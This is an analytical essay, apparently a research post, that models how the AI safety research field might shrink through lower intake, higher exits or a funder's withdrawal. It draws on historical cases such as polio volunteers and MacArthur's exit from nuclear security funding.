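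These figures are illustrations, and they depend heavily on the borrowed exit rate. The survey in which only 40% of alignment researchers had two years' experience implied that about 23% leave each year. At that rate the field needs 264 newcomers a year to grow by 21%. Halving the intake and doubling the exits would then cut it from 600 to 456 in one year. That survey probably exaggerated turnover, but the true rate need not be nearly so high to change the forecast. If e is the ordinary exit rate, growth after the shock is

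(21% + e) ÷ 2 − 2e = 10.5% − 1.5e,

which is positive only if e is below 7%.

The number of people entering AI safety also depends more on funding than on how worried people are about catastrophic risk. MATS could still fill its places if it had half as many applicants, but it could not fund all of those places on half its budget.

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of three ways alarm might fade. The changes in intake and exits are guesses, largest where the original reason for the work disappears and smallest where people can still argue that the danger will just come later than expected.

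| Situation | Intake | Exit rate | After one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment appears solved | Falls by 80% | Triples | 551 | About 410 |
| Better evidence lowers the estimate | Falls by half | Doubles | 623 | About 700 |
| A publicised date passes quietly | Falls by 30% | Rises by half | 667 | About 890 |

### If alignment appears to be solved

A method that reliably kept very capable systems under control would make much alignment research redundant. Researchers with few friends in the field and good offers elsewhere would probably leave first, and students would stop training for it. Some people already imagine leaving. In *How are you preparing for the possibility of an AI bust*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, one person described spending savings on AI safety work despite having an easy, well-paid job available. Asked to imagine success, the writer answered,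 "Go back to living my life without existing in a state of fear". That is only a stated intention, and people are poor judges of what they will do after a victory, as with the polio foundation's chapter leaders, who had sounded loyal before the vaccine.

Other researchers would deny that anyone had solved the problem, and selective exit would make them a growing share of safety staff.

AI companies would keep hiring people to apply the method to each new model and to stop criminals from misusing the model. Regulators would need inspectors to check that every developer used the method, much as health departments still had to get Salk's polio vaccine to children. The new aims would probably be ones researchers have already proposed, such as preventing a small group from seizing power or protecting AI systems that might suffer. Safety organisations would also have a success to cite when raising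 money.

Solving alignment would remove an obstacle to selling more powerful AI, so people who own shares in AI companies could become richer just as they lost interest in alignment. Safety organisations would then have to compete with other charities for that money. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that nonprofits working on global health and animal welfare already hope for gifts from Anthropic's newly wealthy employees. Alignment research would most likely shrink, while organisations with a new aim and a rich donor would continue.

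### If better evidence lowers the estimate

If research showed that the danger had always been smaller than people feared, the field could develop as either asteroid research or nuclear winter research did, depending largely on whether a defined task remained. For example, if tests showed that single AI agents almost never deceive their users but that large teams of agents sometimes do, researchers would know what to study next. A law requiring companies to test such teams would keep some researchers employed. If experts just became less worried in general, researchers would have no such task to propose to funders.

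If estimates of catastrophic risk fell, funders might react sooner than researchers. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes for analyses that changed its views on AI. Nick Beckstead, who worked there, put the chance of a catastrophe from loss of control at 15% if AGI arrived by 2070. The fund offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved this figure down to 7% or up to 35%, and $1.5 million for one that moved it below 3% or above 75%. It asked for large changes because they would affect its grants more clearly. Open Philanthropy later ran a similar contest and received 135 entries.

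The fund said that a figure of 7% would significantly alter its thinking, though it did not promise to stop giving at that point. Dalrymple reached an estimate of 5–8% in January 2026, a range that includes the fund's threshold, and stayed in the field. A funder could therefore lose interest at an estimate that researchers still found alarming.

Newcomers and researchers who regularly compare causes would probably leave first. Many of those who compare causes would move to preventing pandemics or nuclear war. AI companies and government agencies would keep hiring for security and testing. Nonprofits would add new aims to their original one, as the larger peace groups did. They would find it harder to raise money than if the problem had been solved, because donors who had paid to prevent a catastrophe might feel misled.

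### If a publicised date passes quietly

This situation could arise soon. If 2028 ended without the AI that the AI Futures Project expects in 2027, critics would find it easy to attack such forecasts. *What happens if we have another AI winter* imagines one saying, "They said AGI by 2030, and here we are with slightly better chatbots", but it still advises people to act as if AGI could come within about five years.

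The people who had arranged their lives around the predicted date would be under the most pressure to leave. A researcher living on savings or a series of short fellowships cannot wait indefinitely. People with secure jobs and friends in the field would mostly stay and revise their forecasts. Advocacy groups would lose casual supporters, who would have little reason to act until someone named another date.

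Even a collapse of the AI industry would not reassure some researchers. In the LessWrong discussion of what people would do after a crash like the dot-com bust, one person expected most AI start-ups to fail but thought that discoveries would continue in a few laboratories protected from the market. Someone who believes this might not lower their p(doom) even if share prices halved.

Expecting superhuman AI later also makes slow work more attractive. Someone who expects it in fifteen years rather than two has more reason to start a five-year doctorate or a new university department. Universities might therefore gain people who leave campaign groups and short fellowships. The field would probably add fewer new aims than if the problem had been solved, since most of its members would still believe in the original aim.

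Employers and donors would be worse off than in the other two situations. If the date passed because progress had slowed, AI companies might miss their sales targets and cut safety staff along with other staff. Donors who owned AI shares would lose money as they became less alarmed. Government agencies would be the steadiest employers as long as the law gave them duties.

### If a funder leaves first

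The forecast models departures as separate decisions spread over several years, but a large funder can end many jobs with one decision. If a funder that pays for a quarter of the 600 technical posts withdrew, the field would lose 150 posts, equal to nearly six years of ordinary exits at 4.4% a year, even if every researcher were as worried about catastrophic risk as before.

Something similar happened in nuclear security, the field that tries to prevent nuclear war and the spread of nuclear weapons. The MacArthur Foundation, a large American charity, spent $100 million on the field between 2015 and 2020, according to its *Nuclear Challenges*. In 2021 it told the groups it funded that it would leave. Toma (2022) calculated in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* that MacArthur had supplied about $15 million of the roughly $47 million that private donors gave each year,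 or about a third. MacArthur itself estimated its share at about 45%.

The nuclear danger had not fallen when MacArthur wound down its grants. Toma argued that it had been rising since 2015, and Russia invaded Ukraine during the wind-down. Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down* reports that an evaluation had found no "clear line of sight" between the foundation's strategy and its goals in the time allowed. Funders can therefore leave a field because they doubt that its work is succeeding. They could have the same doubt about AI safety, since many alignment researchers do not think current research is on track.

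Toma predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain" with very high confidence. Later accounts are milder. MacArthur spread $30 million in closing grants over three years, and another funder, Longview Philanthropy, expected to give about $10 million a year. John Tierney, who runs the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, wrote that it was losing its largest grant, worth $335,000 a year. He later told Inside Philanthropy that the centre was "very stable" and would adjust. The head of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* called the withdrawal disruptive. Toma was trying to attract donors, and a director who admits to a crisis may frighten them off, so both sides had reasons to slant their accounts. None of these accounts includes a count of the experts who left.

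The Future Fund disappeared much faster, for reasons unrelated to its estimate of the danger. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, while the prize contest was still open, and the fund's staff resigned. *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* explains that the largest remaining funder, Open Philanthropy, then paused most new grants for AI risk, pandemic preparedness and the growth of effective altruism, though it honoured existing commitments. Open Philanthropy expected more applications after FTX's collapse, and its own capital had shrunk, partly because Meta's share price had fallen.

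AI safety nearly tripled in size between 2022 and 2025, despite the loss of funding when FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. But Open Philanthropy was still funding the field, and ChatGPT, released the same month, drew far more attention to AI. Losing a funder while interest is falling could do more lasting harm.

The field still relies heavily on that one funder, now called Coefficient Giving. *AI safety funder bulletin* credits it with $400 million of the roughly $540 million that the listed funders gave in 2025. Its forecast for 2026 is $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, $350 million from Longview and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. The $1 billion figure is probably too high. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, Coefficient Giving expects to give $2 billion in total, about half of it to global health charities. The remaining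 billion has to cover all its other causes, including animal welfare.

More funders would make the field less vulnerable to losing any one of them, but much of the new money comes from the same few companies. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the company's IPO price. Pollard reports that many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. TNW warns that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Coefficient Giving is partly an exception because most of its money comes from a Facebook fortune, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Having a different source of money did not protect it in 2022, when technology shares fell together.

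### Should people leave?

If the chance of catastrophe falls from 20% to 2%, preventing it is worth a tenth as much, other things equal. Suppose one researcher's career removes one part in 100,000 of the danger, and a catastrophe would kill all 8.1 billion people. At 20% her career saves 16,200 lives on average, and at 2% it saves 1,620. If she could save 500 lives in another job, she should stay in either case. If she could save 5,000, she should leave once the risk has fallen. The figure of one part in 100,000 is invented, and a real researcher would struggle to estimate her own to within a factor of ten.

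Some people think the stakes are too high for a fall in perceived risk to matter. When the forum writer who had lowered their p(doom) from 80% to 20–40% said that at 5% they would probably no longer feel responsible for the problem, a commenter replied that even a 1% risk outweighed almost any other moral duty. The writer accepted the logic, since 1% of seven billion people is 70 million expected deaths, but found it far harder to care about a risk that small.

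The 70 million figure measures the whole problem, but a person choosing a job needs to know how much of it they can remove. Counting future generations enormously raises the stakes of engineered pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI. It is therefore a reason for them to work on whichever of these dangers they can reduce most, which may no longer be AI if its risk has fallen tenfold.

When the risk falls, the share of the remaining risk that each extra researcher can remove may also change. If the problem turned out to be easier than people had thought, that share might rise, and a tenfold rise would cancel the tenfold fall in risk. If the risk fell because researchers had already used the best ideas, the next person would remove a smaller share, and the case for leaving would be stronger than the first calculation suggests.

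Deciding whether to leave is hardest when the risk is low only because people are working on it. Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 12% with no researchers, 5% with 100 and 2% with 600. The first 100 researchers lower it by an average of 0.07 percentage points each, and the other 500 by only 0.006 points each. One of the 600 can leave with almost no effect on the risk, and Garriga-Alonso seems to have reasoned like this when he quit. But if all 600 left because the risk was only 2%, it would return to 12%.

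A researcher therefore needs two estimates of the risk of catastrophe, one if safety work continues and one if it stops. Polls of p(doom) seldom separate them. Most people could reasonably move to other problems if the estimates are close. If they are far apart, the people with the best alternatives should leave first, gradually enough that others can notice if the danger starts to rise. Employers and funders could help by deciding in advance which teams they would keep.

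### Why AI safety may not follow the pattern

Most people in the historical cases were volunteers. AI safety researchers are paid, which could keep them in the field, though job offers elsewhere could draw them away. They may find it harder to return to universities than nuclear winter researchers did. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field that has its own training and funding and self-publishes its research, partly because people who expect AGI within two years see little point in spending months on a formal paper. Universities may give self-published work little credit. This obstacle seems to be shrinking, since the number of safety papers at several machine learning conferences rose more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2026. People who leave are still more likely to go to AI companies, which can judge their code directly, than to universities.

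Companies also want some safety work for commercial reasons, whereas no firm needed a nuclear freeze to sell its products. This demand should keep the number of safety jobs higher than we would expect from the voluntary movements, though it does less to protect research on whether future systems might seize power.

The most serious objection is that AI keeps changing. Polio did not become more dangerous after 1955, and an asteroid found to be harmless normally remains so for the century over which astronomers can calculate its orbit. A reassuring test of today's AI may reveal little about a system built two years later. Low risk estimates might therefore last only months, and a new model or accident could bring recruits back before the field had shrunk much. In that case the five-year forecasts would exaggerate the losses, because they assume that intake stays low throughout. The peace groups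 that mobilised against the Gulf War in 1991 may be a better guide to such a field than the polio volunteers.

AI could also reduce the number of human researchers without making anyone less afraid. If systems that can replace the best AI researchers do arrive in 2027, they will presumably be able to do much of the safety work too. Organisations might then stop hiring junior staff even though their leaders were more alarmed than ever. If safety teams shrank in 2028, an observer would need to ask the people who had left whether they had become less worried or AI had taken over their work.
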